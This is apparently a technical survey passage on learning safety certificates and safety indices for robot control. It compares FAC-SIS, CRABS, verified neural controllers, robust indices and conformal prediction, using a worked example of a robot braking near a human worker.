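A Lagrange multiplier turns a constraint into a price. FAC-SIS gives each state its own multiplier λ(x) ≥ 0, which a neural network computes, and combines reward and violations in one function:

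L(π, λ, φ) = average over x of [ −V(x) + λ(x)·g(x) ]

Here V(x) is the expected total reward from x onward under policy π, with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts π to lower L, by earning reward and avoiding violations, and adjusts the multipliers to raise L, so λ(x) grows wherever g(x) is positive and shrinks towards zero wherever it is negative.

Suppose the braking robot updates its control every 0.01 seconds, with η = 0 and the linear index φ = 0.5 − d + k·v at k = 0.2. Just outside the safe set at 0.5 m/s, braking harder than about 2.5 m/s² makes φ fall. An untrained policy may not brake, so the multiplier at that state rises until the penalty outweighs the reward for maintaining speed. The policy then learns to brake, and the multiplier stops growing.

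At 2 m/s, φ rises by about 0.012 per step even under full braking. No action satisfies the constraint, so the multiplier keeps growing however well the policy learns. Unlimited growth in the multiplier therefore indicates a problem with the certificate at that state, not with the policy.

The same multipliers weight the certificate's update, so it concentrates on these states. At a state just outside the safe set with a speed of 2 m/s, full braking reduces the speed by 0.04 m/s in one step. The derivative of g with respect to k is therefore −0.04, and gradient descent raises k. This is the right correction because the linear index needs k = 0.5.

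In practice, the multipliers cannot exceed a ceiling λ_max. Once the policy and the multipliers have reached their best values for a given φ, the product λ(x)·g(x) is zero wherever a safe action exists. Everywhere else the multiplier is at its ceiling, which gives

L = λ_max·J(φ) + Δ, with J(φ) = average over x of max(0, g(x))

where Δ is minus the average reward. Lowering L by changing φ thus also lowers the average violation J, and one function can train all three parts:

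min over φ of max over λ of min over π of L(π, λ, φ)

The derivation treats Δ as independent of φ, which is not strictly true because a stricter certificate restricts the policy and can lower its reward. With a high ceiling, violations outweigh reward, but among certificates with no violations, the best is the one that permits the most reward.

### Three speeds of training

FAC-SIS updates the policy, the multipliers and the certificate together, with the policy learning fastest and the certificate slowest. Solving the nested problem exactly would mean retraining the policy and the multipliers after every small change to the certificate. If the certificate changed as fast as the policy, it would adjust to violations that occur only because the policy has not yet learned to brake.

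Ma and colleagues prove that this scheme converges to a locally optimal certificate with a locally optimal policy and multipliers. They assume that the policy learns fastest, the multipliers more slowly and the certificate slowest, with the ratio of each learning rate to the next faster one shrinking to zero. Each part then behaves as if the faster ones had already converged.

The settings in their experiments do not meet this assumption. They updated the policy every 3 gradient steps, the multipliers every 12 and the certificate every 24, which is the right order. But the policy's learning rate fell from 0.00003 to 0.000001 during training, while the multipliers' rate stayed at 0.000005. By the end, the multipliers were changing slightly faster than the policy, even allowing for their less frequent updates. The theorem supports the general design, but only the experimental results can show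 whether these training runs worked.

### Results in Safety Gym

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal or pushes an object while avoiding obstacles. Ma and colleagues used six of its environments and trained from five random seeds in each. Their index was

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·ḋ

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed and ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes. Training adjusted only σ, n and k. With σ = 0 and n = 1, this is the linear index of the braking robot, because ḋ = −v.

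The experiments compared FAC-SIS with five baselines. Two used the same policy-learning method with a fixed index, either the distance rule or a hand-designed index. The other three were standard algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning, with the permitted cost set to zero.

FAC-SIS was the only method whose final policies had zero violations in every environment. The distance rule gave the worst safety results, as the braking example would suggest. The hand-designed index failed in the environments with larger obstacles, and none of the standard algorithms reached zero violations in any environment. FAC-SIS earned less reward on the goal-reaching tasks but comparable reward on the pushing tasks. It has no mechanism to prevent collisions during training, so the zero-violation result applies only to the trained policies.

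Ma and colleagues also tested the certificate directly, because a policy can avoid collisions even if its certificate is invalid. In a simpler environment with one circular hazard, they ran 100 trajectories with each index and recorded how often the robot reached a state with no safe action.

| Index | σ | k | n | Successful trajectories | Trajectories with no safe action at some state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
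| Distance rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Hand-designed | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 30% |
| FAC-SIS | 0.096 | 0.782 | 1.149 | 99% | 1% |
| Index from an earlier design rule | 0.04 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 0% |

The learned index did much better than the hand-designed one, but the index from the design rule did slightly better than both. The design-rule index differs from the hand-designed one only in σ, so a better value of σ was enough to remove every failure in this test. The learned index had a slightly lower average tracking error, 3.38 against 3.46. Ma and colleagues suggest that it is less cautious because it only has to work in the region that the policy visits. Its one failure in 100 trajectories is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%.

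Ma and colleagues then computed the largest possible safe set by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and compared it with the learned set in three slices, each at a different robot heading. The set from the hand-designed index included states from which a collision was unavoidable. In all three slices, the learned set lay inside the largest one, so it excluded those states, but it was visibly smaller. They attribute the difference partly to the simple formula.

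This comparison does not establish validity either, because a set can contain only recoverable states without being forward invariant. The braking robot's linear index with k = 0.25 gives such a set.

### Why a low loss does not establish validity

FAC-SIS minimises an average violation, so it is minimax training only in a loose sense. It minimises the average because each state's multiplier has its own ceiling, λ_max. The multipliers can therefore penalise every violating state at once, and the sum of these penalties is proportional to the average. If the multipliers instead had to share a fixed total, L would be largest with all the weight on the worst state, and the loss would be the maximum violation.

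The average also covers only states the policy visits. Suppose the braking robot learns from its reward to approach at no more than 1 m/s. At k = 0.25, full braking then keeps φ from rising at every state in the training data, and the loss is zero. If a new task sends the robot toward the worker at 2 m/s, φ rises at 1 m/s at the boundary and no control can stop it. Because the policy affects which states test the certificate, training with a cautious policy can fail to reveal a bad certificate.

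Ma and colleagues checked the visited region for unsafe states by dividing the states and actions into fine grids and trying every action at each state. The states without a safe action overlapped very little with the visited ones for all three sets of starting positions. This is good evidence for the region they sampled, but not for states that the robot reaches only after a push or a sensor fault.

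The convergence theorem establishes only that training reaches a local optimum of the loss. The loss there may be positive, so the limit need not be a valid certificate, although the paper's abstract describes it as one. For example, suppose one state violates the constraint by 0.5 − k whenever the learned parameter k is below 0.5, and another violates it by k − 0.3 whenever k is above 0.3. Every k between 0.3 and 0.5 gives a total violation of 0.2, which is the lowest possible. Training can converge to any of these values, and none of them gives a valid certificate.

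An index with only three parameters makes this outcome more likely, because each parameter affects the whole state space. A neural network, which Ma and colleagues name as future work, could correct one region without disturbing another, but the convergence theorem would still guarantee only a local optimum.

### What stops the index from calling every state safe

An index that is negative everywhere satisfies the safe action constraint trivially, because every next state is in the safe set. For the braking robot with n = 1 and k = 0.25, any σ below −1 makes φ negative at every distance and speed. The average violation is then zero, however close the policy drives the robot to the worker. Training favours this index because it permits the highest reward.

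Violations that begin inside the safe set push training toward lowering φ. When a robot crosses the boundary, g(x) equals φ(x′), and the easiest way to reduce it is to lower φ at the new state x′. Lowering σ always does this, as Ma and colleagues show in their derivation, and lowering k does it whenever the robot is approaching. The update then removes the violation by classifying the new state as safe, when it should have excluded the previous state from the safe set.

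This push can outweigh the correct one. Suppose the braking robot crosses the boundary at 2 m/s with k = 0.2 and brakes fully. The crossing step contributes a derivative of 1.96 with respect to k. The next 29 steps, during which φ keeps rising, contribute −0.04 each. The total is 0.8, so if all the multipliers are equal, training on this run lowers k, although the robot needs a larger k.

In the experiments, training lowered σ from 0.3 to about 0.1 and k from 1 to 0.78. Lowering σ made sense because the index started with n = 2. With n = 2, the index rises at a rate of 2dv as the robot approaches, so the condition is harder to satisfy when the boundary is further out, and a smaller σ brings the boundary closer.

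But σ must not fall below zero. At the minimum distance, φ = σ + k·v, so with σ ≥ 0 and k > 0 the robot counts as safe only if it is not approaching. With σ = −0.1 and k = 0.5, it could approach at up to 0.2 m/s at that distance and still count as safe. The loss has no term to stop σ from falling, so the FAC-SIS experiments relied for protection on their starting point, slow updates to the certificate, and a gradient that weakens as violations disappear.

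A follow-up makes the restriction explicit. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization*, require σ, k and n to be positive. They also found FAC-SIS overcautious, and added a penalty on large index values:

a·(σ + d_min)ⁿ + b·k

where a and b are positive weights. In a simulation of two aircraft avoiding each other, the resulting unsafe set was smaller than that of FAC-SIS and still covered every truly unsafe state. The penalty pushes the index further toward permissiveness, so the positive limits matter even more. Zheng and colleagues concede that the convergence analysis no longer applies, because the penalty keeps a gradient even when there are no violations.

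Other methods rule out the trivial index by design. Liu, Liu and Dolan's network can only remove states from the allowable set. The three methods below build the unsafe states into the formula for the certificate, add a loss term for those states, or certify a different property.

### CRABS and safety during training

A robot that works beside people needs to avoid hitting them while it is still learning. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2022) therefore aim for no safety violations during or after training. (This Ma is Tengyu Ma, not Haitong Ma.) Their algorithm, CRABS, starts with a policy that is safe but earns little reward, and extends the region it can certify as safe.

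With the sign converted, their certificate is

φ(x) = ln(1 + exp(f(x) − f(x₀))) + B(x) − 1

where f is a neural network and x₀ is the starting state. B is a hand-written function that is close to 0 at most acceptable states and above 1 at unacceptable ones. The logarithm is always positive, so φ is positive at every unacceptable state whatever the network's weights are. At the starting state it is ln 2 − 1, or about −0.31. The certificate therefore cannot call an unacceptable state safe or exclude the starting state.

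CRABS also learns a model of the dynamics. For each state and action, the model predicts a set of possible next states. Luo and Ma call the model calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. The certificate's training problem is then

min over φ of max over x in the safe set, and x′ in the predicted set, of φ(x′)

If the maximum is zero or less, the policy keeps the system in the safe set under all of the model's predictions. Unlike the loss in FAC-SIS, this is a true maximum and covers states the robot has never visited.

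The inner loop keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them by gradient steps with random noise, using the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. Without the noise, many searches would end at the same state. The outer loop averages the gradient over several bad states. Unlike Liu, Liu and Dolan's update, its formula includes a term for the movement of the safe set's boundary.

Each round of CRABS has four steps:

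1. The robot collects new data. At each moment it samples 100 noisy variants of the policy's action and uses one whose predicted next states are all in the safe set. If there is none, it uses the policy's own action.
2. The algorithm refits the dynamics model to all the data so far.
3. It trains the certificate for the current policy, with a penalty for shrinking the previous safe set.
4. It trains the policy to earn more reward while still satisfying the certificate.

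As the model improves, its predicted sets shrink and more states can pass the test. The robot can then explore further and collect data that improve the model again.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state variables. In three of the tasks, the highest rewards lie close to the safety limit. One, for example, rewards swinging a pole as far as possible without letting it fall to the horizontal. CRABS had no safety violations in four runs of each task, while the four methods they compared it with had many, often hundreds. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, earned more reward than CRABS on both cart-pole tasks. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with one they had designed by hand, CRABS had many violations and earned little reward.

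The count of zero violations excludes those made while training the initial safe policy. Luo and Ma obtained that policy by running SAC for 100,000 steps, checking it every 10,000 steps and keeping the first safe version. SAC does nothing to prevent violations, so this preparation would not be acceptable on a real robot. An engineer would have to obtain the initial policy another way, for example by writing a simple controller that keeps the robot still.

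Calibration is the assumption more likely to fail. CRABS approximates the set of possible next states with the predictions of five neural networks that differ only in their random initialisation and the order of their training data. If all five were trained on data from a dry floor, they may all predict that the robot can brake at 4 m/s² on a wet patch where it can brake at only 3 m/s². The true next state is then outside the predicted set, and the certificate's condition no longer protects the robot. Luo and Ma state that they do not offer an end-to-end formal guarantee, and they identify the learned model as the main obstacle to using CRABS on systems with more state variables.

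### Zhao and colleagues' solver

A designer who knows the equations of motion can ask for a proof. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, train a controller network and a certificate network together on a grid of states, without running any simulations. The loss adds up three kinds of violation:

- φ is above zero at a possible starting state
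- φ is zero or below at an unsafe state
- φ fails to decrease at a state close to the boundary, under the action that the controller chooses

The first term prevents the certificate from classifying every state as unsafe, and the second prevents it from classifying every state as safe. Training stops when the loss is zero at every grid point.

Zero loss on a grid is not a proof, so a logic solver called iSAT3 then checks the three conditions over the whole region. If the check fails, Zhao and colleagues increase the margin required in the loss, retrain the networks and repeat the check. For a car that had to follow a straight path, the first pair of networks had zero loss but failed the check. After Zhao and colleagues raised the required rate of decrease at the boundary from 0 to 0.01, the solver proved that the retrained networks met the conditions. This method does not add counterexamples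 from the solver to the training data, so retraining uses only the fact that some condition failed.

The method produced verified controllers for five systems with two or three state variables. The networks were tiny, with 5 hidden units for the controller and 10 for the certificate. Verification took between 5 and 15 seconds for the three systems with two state variables, and 22 and 101 minutes for the two systems with three. Training averaged less than 15 minutes for every system, so verification was the slower step for the two larger systems.

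The proof does not show how well the controller does its job. The verified car stayed within 5 metres of its path, as required, but settled far from the path. Zhao and colleagues had to add loss terms that reward settling at the right place. Their basic controller can also output unlimited steering commands. For the car, they showed that capping the network's output fixes this, and a proof for the capped controller would automatically account for the actuator limits.

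### Dissipativity is not the same as safety

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, certify a property called dissipativity, which limits how strongly disturbances can affect a system. It uses a storage function S, which is never negative and is zero at the target state, much like stored energy. A supply rate s(w, e) limits how much storage a disturbance w can add when the system's error is e. Over any number of time steps, the system must satisfy

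S(final state) − S(initial state) ≤ sum of s(w, e)

A common choice is s = γ²·|w|² − |e|². Since S(final state) is at least zero, the inequality then implies

sum of |e|² ≤ γ² × (sum of |w|²) + S(initial state)

so the total squared error is at most γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus an amount that depends on where the system started. If the disturbance stops, the error must die away.

Staying in a safe set does not imply satisfying the inequality, or the reverse. A robot that rocks back and forth forever between 0.6 m and 1 m from a worker, with no disturbance, never breaks the 0.5 m limit. It still fails the inequality, which requires its error to die away when there is no disturbance. A robot that comes within 0.4 m of the worker after a disturbance and then settles at its target breaks the limit but can satisfy the inequality.

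Junnarkar and colleagues also require the system to stay in the certified region under every allowed disturbance and model error. This property is forward invariance, but the method certifies the largest region it can without any unsafe states being specified. To use such a result for safety, an engineer would have to check that the region contains no unsafe states.

Their training starts from a controller and storage function produced by an existing method. It then minimises the average violation at random states and at counterexamples found by gradient search, with an extra term that rewards a larger region. When the search finds no violations for several rounds, the algorithm extends the region to states from which simulated runs still reach the target. Finally, a verifier from the CROWN family proves both conditions on the largest region it can.

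| | FAC-SIS | CRABS | Zhao and colleagues | Junnarkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required in advance | A formula for the index | A safe initial policy | Equations of motion | Equations of motion, limits on disturbance and model error, an initial controller |
| Training reduces | Average violation at visited states | Largest violation found in the safe set | Total violation on a grid | Average violation at random states and counterexamples |
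| Proof for the trained networks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Property | Staying in a safe set | Staying in a safe set, also during training | Never reaching an unsafe state | Dissipativity and staying in the certified region |
| Tests | Six Safety Gym environments | Four pendulum and cart-pole tasks | Five systems | One pendulum in two experiments |

Junnarkar and colleagues ran their tests on a simulated pendulum whose motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. In the first experiment, a disturbance changed the torque by up to 10% of the motor's limit. They measured the certified region by its area in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

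| Method | Certified area | Relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix-inequality baseline | 0.16 | 1 |
| Same controller and storage function, with the new verifier | 8.2 | 51.2 |
| Trained storage function, original controller | 10.8 | 67.5 |
| Storage function and controller trained together | 12.5 | 78.1 |

The abstract reports a region up to 78 times larger than the baseline's, but most of that gain comes from the new verifier rather than from training. The baseline replaces the pendulum's nonlinear parts with quadratic bounds, which allow many behaviours that are impossible for the real pendulum. The new verifier analyses those parts directly, and this alone makes the region 51 times larger. Training the storage function and the controller together enlarges it by a further 52%, but the resulting region is only 16% larger than the one obtained by training the storage function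 alone.

The performance bound in this experiment is also weak, because γ is 100. Under a constant disturbance of 0.075 N·m, the largest allowed, the bound permits a typical error of 7.5 in mixed units of radians and radians per second. The proof is mainly useful for showing that the pendulum stays in the region and settles once the disturbance stops.

The second experiment replaced the disturbance with an unknown error of up to 25% in the motor's torque. Joint training produced a region 10 times as large as the baseline's and 14% larger than the original controller's. Verification took 96 of the 115 minutes.

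## Guarantees when the model or the human is uncertain

Junnarkar and colleagues knew the maximum error in their pendulum's torque, and their proof covers every error up to that limit. A designer who certifies a robot to work beside a person has to set a limit on what the person might do.

In the braking example, the worker has stood still so far. Suppose instead that she can accelerate toward the robot at up to 1 m/s². The closing speed v then changes at the rate w − b, where b is the robot's braking, at most 4 m/s², and w is her acceleration. For the linear index φ = 0.5 − d + k·v, this gives

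φ̇ = v − k·b + k·w

Under full braking, the worst-case rate of change of φ is v − 3k. Setting k = 0.6 left a margin when the worker stood still, but now φ rises at 0.2 m/s at the top speed of 2 m/s. To prevent this, k has to be at least 2/3.

| Index | Distance required at 2 m/s | φ̇ at 2 m/s, worker still | φ̇ at 2 m/s, worker accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, k = 0.6 | 1.7 m | −0.4 | 0.2 |
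| Linear, k = 2/3 | 1.83 m | −0.67 | 0 |
| Linear, k = 0.7 | 1.9 m | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 + v²/8 − d | 1.0 m | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 + v²/6 − d | 1.17 m | −0.67 | 0 |

The physical minimum at top speed is 1.17 m, because the robot can now count on reducing the closing speed at only 3 m/s². This assumes the robot can back away. The closing speed takes two thirds of a second to reach zero, and by then the worker is moving at 0.67 m/s, so the robot must be retreating at the same speed. A robot with a wall behind it needs more room. The example also keeps the 2 m/s limit on the closing speed, so the robot has to slow down as the worker speeds up.

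### One control for every disturbance

The disturbance set W contains every disturbance that the certificate has to withstand. A certificate is robust to W if, at every state on its boundary,

min over u in U of max over w in W of φ̇(x, u, w) ≤ 0

This condition requires a single control that keeps φ from rising under every disturbance in W. Filters that also act away from the boundary need a similar condition at every state where they act.

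In this formula, the robot commits to a control before it sees the disturbance. Swapping the minimum and the maximum would let the robot see the disturbance first. The resulting condition is easier to meet, but it applies only to a robot that can foresee the person's next move.

For example, suppose a mobile robot meets a person in a corridor. The robot can shift left (u = −1), right (u = 1) or anything in between, the person steps left (w = −1) or right (w = 1), and φ changes by 0.5 + u·w over the next step. A robot that sees the person's step first can move to the other side, and φ falls by 0.5. If it has to commit first, any shift could be toward the person and raise φ by more than 0.5, so its best choice is to stay put, which still raises φ by 0.5.

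The order makes no difference in the braking example, because the robot's braking and the worker's acceleration are separate terms in φ̇, so full braking is the best response whatever the worker's acceleration. The order can matter when the disturbance changes the control's effect, as an unknown load on a robot arm does.

If the set is too large, no certificate exists. If the worker could accelerate at 4 m/s² indefinitely, full braking would never reduce the closing speed and no value of k would work. A hand can exceed that acceleration briefly, so a realistic set also has to limit the hand's speed or how long the acceleration lasts.

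### Model error, sensing error and human action

Model error is the difference between the real dynamics and the equations. It often persists, so a robot can measure it. If worn brakes can deliver anything from 3.6 to 4 m/s², the worst φ̇ in the example becomes v − 2.6k. The designer then needs k = 0.77, which means a distance of 2.04 m at top speed.

Sensing error makes the filter evaluate φ at the wrong state. If the measured distance can be wrong by 5 cm and the measured speed by 0.1 m/s, then φ can be higher than its measured value by up to 0.05 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 0.13. To be safe, the filter has to add this amount to the measured φ, which raises the required distance to 2.17 m, more than twice the 1.0 m that was enough with perfect knowledge and a stationary worker.

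Better sensors and a better model of the motors do not reduce uncertainty about human action, because a person can do something new at any moment, possibly in response to the robot. The designer has to rely on physical limits, observations of how people behave, or both.

### An index that works for every possible model

In *Persistently Feasible Robust Safe Control by Safety Index Synthesis and Convex Semi-Infinite Programming*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2022) design a robust safety index for a robot with limited actuators. The drift f(x) and the effect of the control g(x) can each take any value in a set that depends on the state. The method requires one control that works for all of these values, as if the robot chose its control first and the worst-case values were chosen afterward.

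An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the coefficients of the index to raise the share of sampled states at which such a control exists. Checking sampled states normally proves nothing about the states between them, so Wei and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to cover those states too. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance δ changes its output by at most L·δ.

In the braking example, this turns a sample into a proof. With k = 0.7, the worst φ̇ on the boundary is v − 2.1, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the designer checks only the ten speeds 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9 m/s, the highest rate is −0.2. Every other speed up to 2 m/s is within 0.1 m/s of one of the ten, so its rate is at most −0.1, and no counterexample exists.

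For a general robot, if every state lies within δ of a sample, each sample has to satisfy the condition with a margin of

ε = δ·[ k_φ·(k_f + k_g·M_u) + k_∇·M_ẋ + k_γ·k_φ ]

k_φ, k_∇ and k_γ are the Lipschitz constants of φ, its gradient and the required rate of decrease. k_f and k_g limit how quickly the sets of possible models change from state to state. M_u is the size of the largest control, and M_ẋ is the fastest rate at which the state can change. The required margin shrinks as the sample gets denser.

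Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm that must not hit a wall. The mass of the second link was uncertain, between 0.1 and 1.9 with a nominal value of 1. The distance rule and a hand-tuned index both left many states without a safe control, while the learned index left none among 250,000 samples. But the paper does not give the Lipschitz constants for the arm, so it is unclear whether the sample was dense enough for a proof. The arm has four state variables. A system with six would need about 125 million samples for the same density.

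The method is sound but not complete, so a robust index may exist even if the search finds none.

### Choosing a safe control at run time

At run time the filter still has to find a control that is safe for every model in the set. Each possible model adds a constraint, so there are infinitely many constraints on a control with only a few components. Mathematicians call this a semi-infinite program. Wei and colleagues solve it by the cutting-plane method:

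1. Find the control closest to the task controller's proposal that is safe for a few models, usually those at the corners of the set.
2. Find the model in the set for which this control does worst.
3. If the control is unsafe for that model, add the model to the list and repeat.

The method alternates between an inner and an outer loop, as minimax training does, but its outer loop changes a control instead of a network's parameters. It converges to the best robust control when the set is a polytope. If the set has another shape, the method uses its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it.

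The shape of the set strongly affects the result. Many earlier methods add one constant to φ̇ to cover all model error, regardless of the state or the control. On a simulated Segway with an uncertain motor, the constant was so large that the robot never moved, while filters that used a polytope or an ellipsoid kept it safe and let it drive.

An ellipsoid can also be too small. For the arm, the researchers fitted a Gaussian distribution to 50 sampled models and took the ellipsoid that should have contained 99.7% of them. The mass enters the equations through a matrix inverse, so the true distribution was not Gaussian and the ellipsoid missed some possible models. In one test, a filter using a 95% ellipsoid violated the distance limit. The polytope did better, but it also came from sampled masses and could have missed more extreme ones.

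### What happens outside the set

If reality goes beyond the disturbance set, the robot can leave the safe set, but a robust certificate may still limit how far. Suppose the filter makes φ fall at a rate of at least γ(φ) whenever φ is positive, and the unmodelled part of the dynamics adds at most r to φ̇. Wei and colleagues prove that the robot stays where

φ ≤ γ⁻¹(r)

because at that level the required decrease cancels the addition. They tested this bound with masses outside the range they had designed for.

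| Mass of the second link | Highest φ observed | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 32.09 | 256.4 |
| 0.08 | 0.41 | 3.51 |
| 1.0 (within the range) | −0.0013 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| 3.0 | 1.51 | 8.75 |

The bound held in every case but was often loose. It does not guarantee that the arm missed the wall, because the larger set may include states that violate the specification.

A certificate that seems overcautious under the designer's assumptions can be a reasonable choice if the designer doubts them, as the braking robot shows. Suppose the worker accelerates at 1.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 1 m/s². With the tight index 0.5 + v²/6 − d, the robot starts full braking at 1.17 m and stops closing in at 0.37 m, which violates the 0.5 m limit. With the linear index and k = 0.7, φ briefly rises to 0.0125, but the robot starts braking at 1.9 m and comes no closer than 1.1 m. It would respect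 the limit up to a worker acceleration of about 2.5 m/s².

### Neural certificates that tolerate errors in the next state

In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) train neural networks as certificates that tolerate disturbances, whereas the indices above have only a few coefficients. Their systems move in discrete steps under a fixed policy and have to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. A certificate V has to be low at the starting states, high at the unsafe ones, and fall by at least ε at every step until the system reaches the goal. The robust version requires this decrease at every state within δ of the predicted next state, where δ limits the change in each coordinate.

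A Lipschitz constant again provides a margin for error. If V has Lipschitz constant L and falls by ε at the predicted next state, then it falls by at least ε − L·δ at every state within δ of that prediction. V therefore still decreases when the prediction error is below ε/L, so a smoother network, which has a smaller L, allows larger errors.

Wang, Wu and Singh compared three ways to train for robustness. The first uses projected gradient steps to search for the worst next state and trains on it. The second adds the margin L·δ to the loss without a search. The third trains on the ordinary conditions but limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. After training, a verifier looks for the largest δ at which it can prove the robust conditions.

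| Training | Proven δ, pendulum | Proven δ, docking | Success in docking, attacks of 0.03 | Success in docking, attacks of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 0.0094 | 41% | 34% |
| Adversarial search | 0.0078 | 0.0131 | 51% | 17% |
| Lipschitz margin | 0.0033 | 0.0156 | 100% | 86% |
| Lipschitz limit | 0.0084 | 0.0172 | 100% | 83% |

In the docking task, a spacecraft with four state variables has to reach a target. The success rates come from 10,000 starting states, with an attack at every step meant to raise V. The abstract reports improvements of up to 4.6 times in the proven δ and 2.4 times in success. The 4.6 refers to the 460% increase on the pendulum, where the robust bound is 5.6 times the standard one. The 2.4 is the ratio of a 100% success rate to a 41% one.

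Adversarial search improved the proven bound on both tasks, but it did not protect the spacecraft against attacks much larger than those used in training. It trained on disturbances of up to 0.01, and at 0.05 it succeeded half as often as standard training, while both Lipschitz methods succeeded more than 80% of the time. But on the pendulum, adversarial search did best against attacks of 0.01, twice its training limit, with 89% success against 70% for the Lipschitz limit. All four methods succeeded in every run with random disturbances of up to 0.05 on both tasks, so random tests would not have revealed these differences.

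The verifier also covered larger disturbances than the Lipschitz formula. For docking, ε was 0.01 and the network's Lipschitz constant was at most 1 for Euclidean distance. In four dimensions, a change of up to δ in each coordinate has a length of up to 2δ, so the formula covers only disturbances below 0.005 per coordinate. The verifier's proof covered disturbances up to 0.0172. A Lipschitz constant bounds the steepest change anywhere in the state space, and a network is usually flatter in the states the system visits.

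These certificates do not cover sensing error, because the policy always acts on the true state. The disturbance set also models human motion poorly. Over a 10-millisecond step, a worker who accelerates at 1 m/s² changes the closing speed by 0.01 m/s and the distance by only 0.05 mm. But a set that allows changes of 0.01 in every coordinate also lets the distance jump by 1 cm per step, as if the worker could suddenly move at 1 m/s. A set with a separate limit for each coordinate would avoid most of this excess.

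### Replacing the equations with a simulator

Engineers often have a simulator of a robot but no usable equations. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter that needs only a black-box simulator, which takes a state and a control and returns the next state. The filter is for mobile robots that avoid obstacles on flat ground, and it uses the same index formula as FAC-SIS.

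A design rule replaces training. If the index is linear in the distance and the time step is very short, the rule reduces to

k ≥ v_max / a_max

where v_max is the highest closing speed and a_max the strongest braking relative to the obstacle. For a stationary worker this gives k = 2/4 = 0.5. If the worker can accelerate at 1 m/s², the robot can count on only 3 m/s² of relative braking, and the rule gives 2/3. Both agree with the values found earlier. With longer time steps, the index also needs a margin σ greater than the distance that the robot can cover in one step, or 2 cm in the earlier example with 10-millisecond updates.

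At run time, the filter tries the proposed action in the simulator. If φ would be too high, the filter picks several random directions in the space of controls and moves along each in steps that double in length until it finds a safe action. It then bisects to find the edge of the safe region and returns the safe action closest to the proposed one. If this fails, it runs a grid search. The design rule ensures that a safe action exists, so a fine enough grid will find one.

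Zhao, He and colleagues prove that the robot never leaves the safe set under the strong assumptions that the dynamics are deterministic, that at most one obstacle is close enough to matter at any time, and that the robot can produce any relative acceleration within the stated limits. A person who moves unpredictably violates the last assumption, because the relative acceleration depends partly on her own acceleration.

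In eight Safety Gym environments, the filter prevented all safety violations by a policy trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, even during training. The filtered policy earned 95% ± 9% of the reward of other safe learning methods. It lost more reward in some tasks, such as the pushing task with four large hazards, where it earned 27% less than PPO without a filter. The filter also worked for a simulated four-legged robot with 12 control inputs, but finding a safe action took 0.46 seconds on average without parallel computing. Nearly all of the filter's computing time goes into simulation.

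The experiments did not test the filter under uncertainty. It queried the same physics simulator that served as the robot's world, so its predictions contained no model error. The researchers leave stochastic dynamics to future work. A designer could simulate several possible movements of the person and accept an action only if φ stays low enough in all of them. This would multiply the number of simulations and cover only the movements the designer thought to include.

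### From a prediction to a disturbance set

A human motion predictor could make W smaller. If it guaranteed that the worker would accelerate at no more than 0.5 m/s², k = 0.57 would be enough, and the robot could come as close as 1.64 m at top speed instead of 1.83 m.

The guarantee would have to hold for as long as the robot takes to stop. With the tight form of the index, the robot must be 1.07 m from the worker if her acceleration is limited to 0.5 m/s², and 1.17 m if the limit is 1 m/s². Suppose a robot that relies on the smaller limit is 1.1 m away when a noise startles the worker and she accelerates at 1 m/s². Full braking can no longer keep the robot 0.5 m from her, because the certificate was valid only for the smaller set of accelerations and the set changed before the robot could stop.

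The robot can use a forecast of the hand's position instead of a limit on the hand's acceleration. At 2 m/s, the robot needs half a second to stop. If a forecaster guaranteed that the hand would stay within 4 cm of the predicted path for that long, the robot could allow for the error by staying 4 cm farther from the path. By comparison, a hand that starts at rest and accelerates at 1 m/s² can move 12.5 cm in half a second. Ruixuan Liu's forecaster kept its error under 4 cm in tests on recorded motion, but those tests do not guarantee the same for the next movement. The certified ranges of Bahari and colleagues do not provide this guarantee either, because they cover only measurement errors.

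An intention label is even less informative. Suppose a verifier proves that sensor errors of up to 2 cm cannot change IADA's "assembling" label for a recorded motion. The proof covers only the network's output for a movement that has already happened, so it doesn't rule out the worker jerking her hand toward the robot a tenth of a second later.

To turn labels into disturbance sets, the designer would need a limit on the motion that can follow each label, such as 0.5 m/s² after "assembling" and much more after "reaching". Evidence that people stay within these limits would have to come from measured motion, not from the classifier. The label can be wrong, as it was for about 8% of the inputs in IADA's test. A filter that uses the smaller limit whenever the network outputs "assembling" would therefore sometimes use it during a reach. If the network cannot rule out a reach, the filter should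 use the larger set.

### Sets with a stated probability

Using a worst-case set means assuming that the person never leaves it. Conformal prediction instead builds a set from past errors, with a minimum probability that it contains the next one. Suppose a designer tests a forecaster on 99 motions that were not in its training data and sorts the errors by size. The next error has at least a 90% probability of being no larger than the 90th smallest of these, whatever the distribution of the errors.

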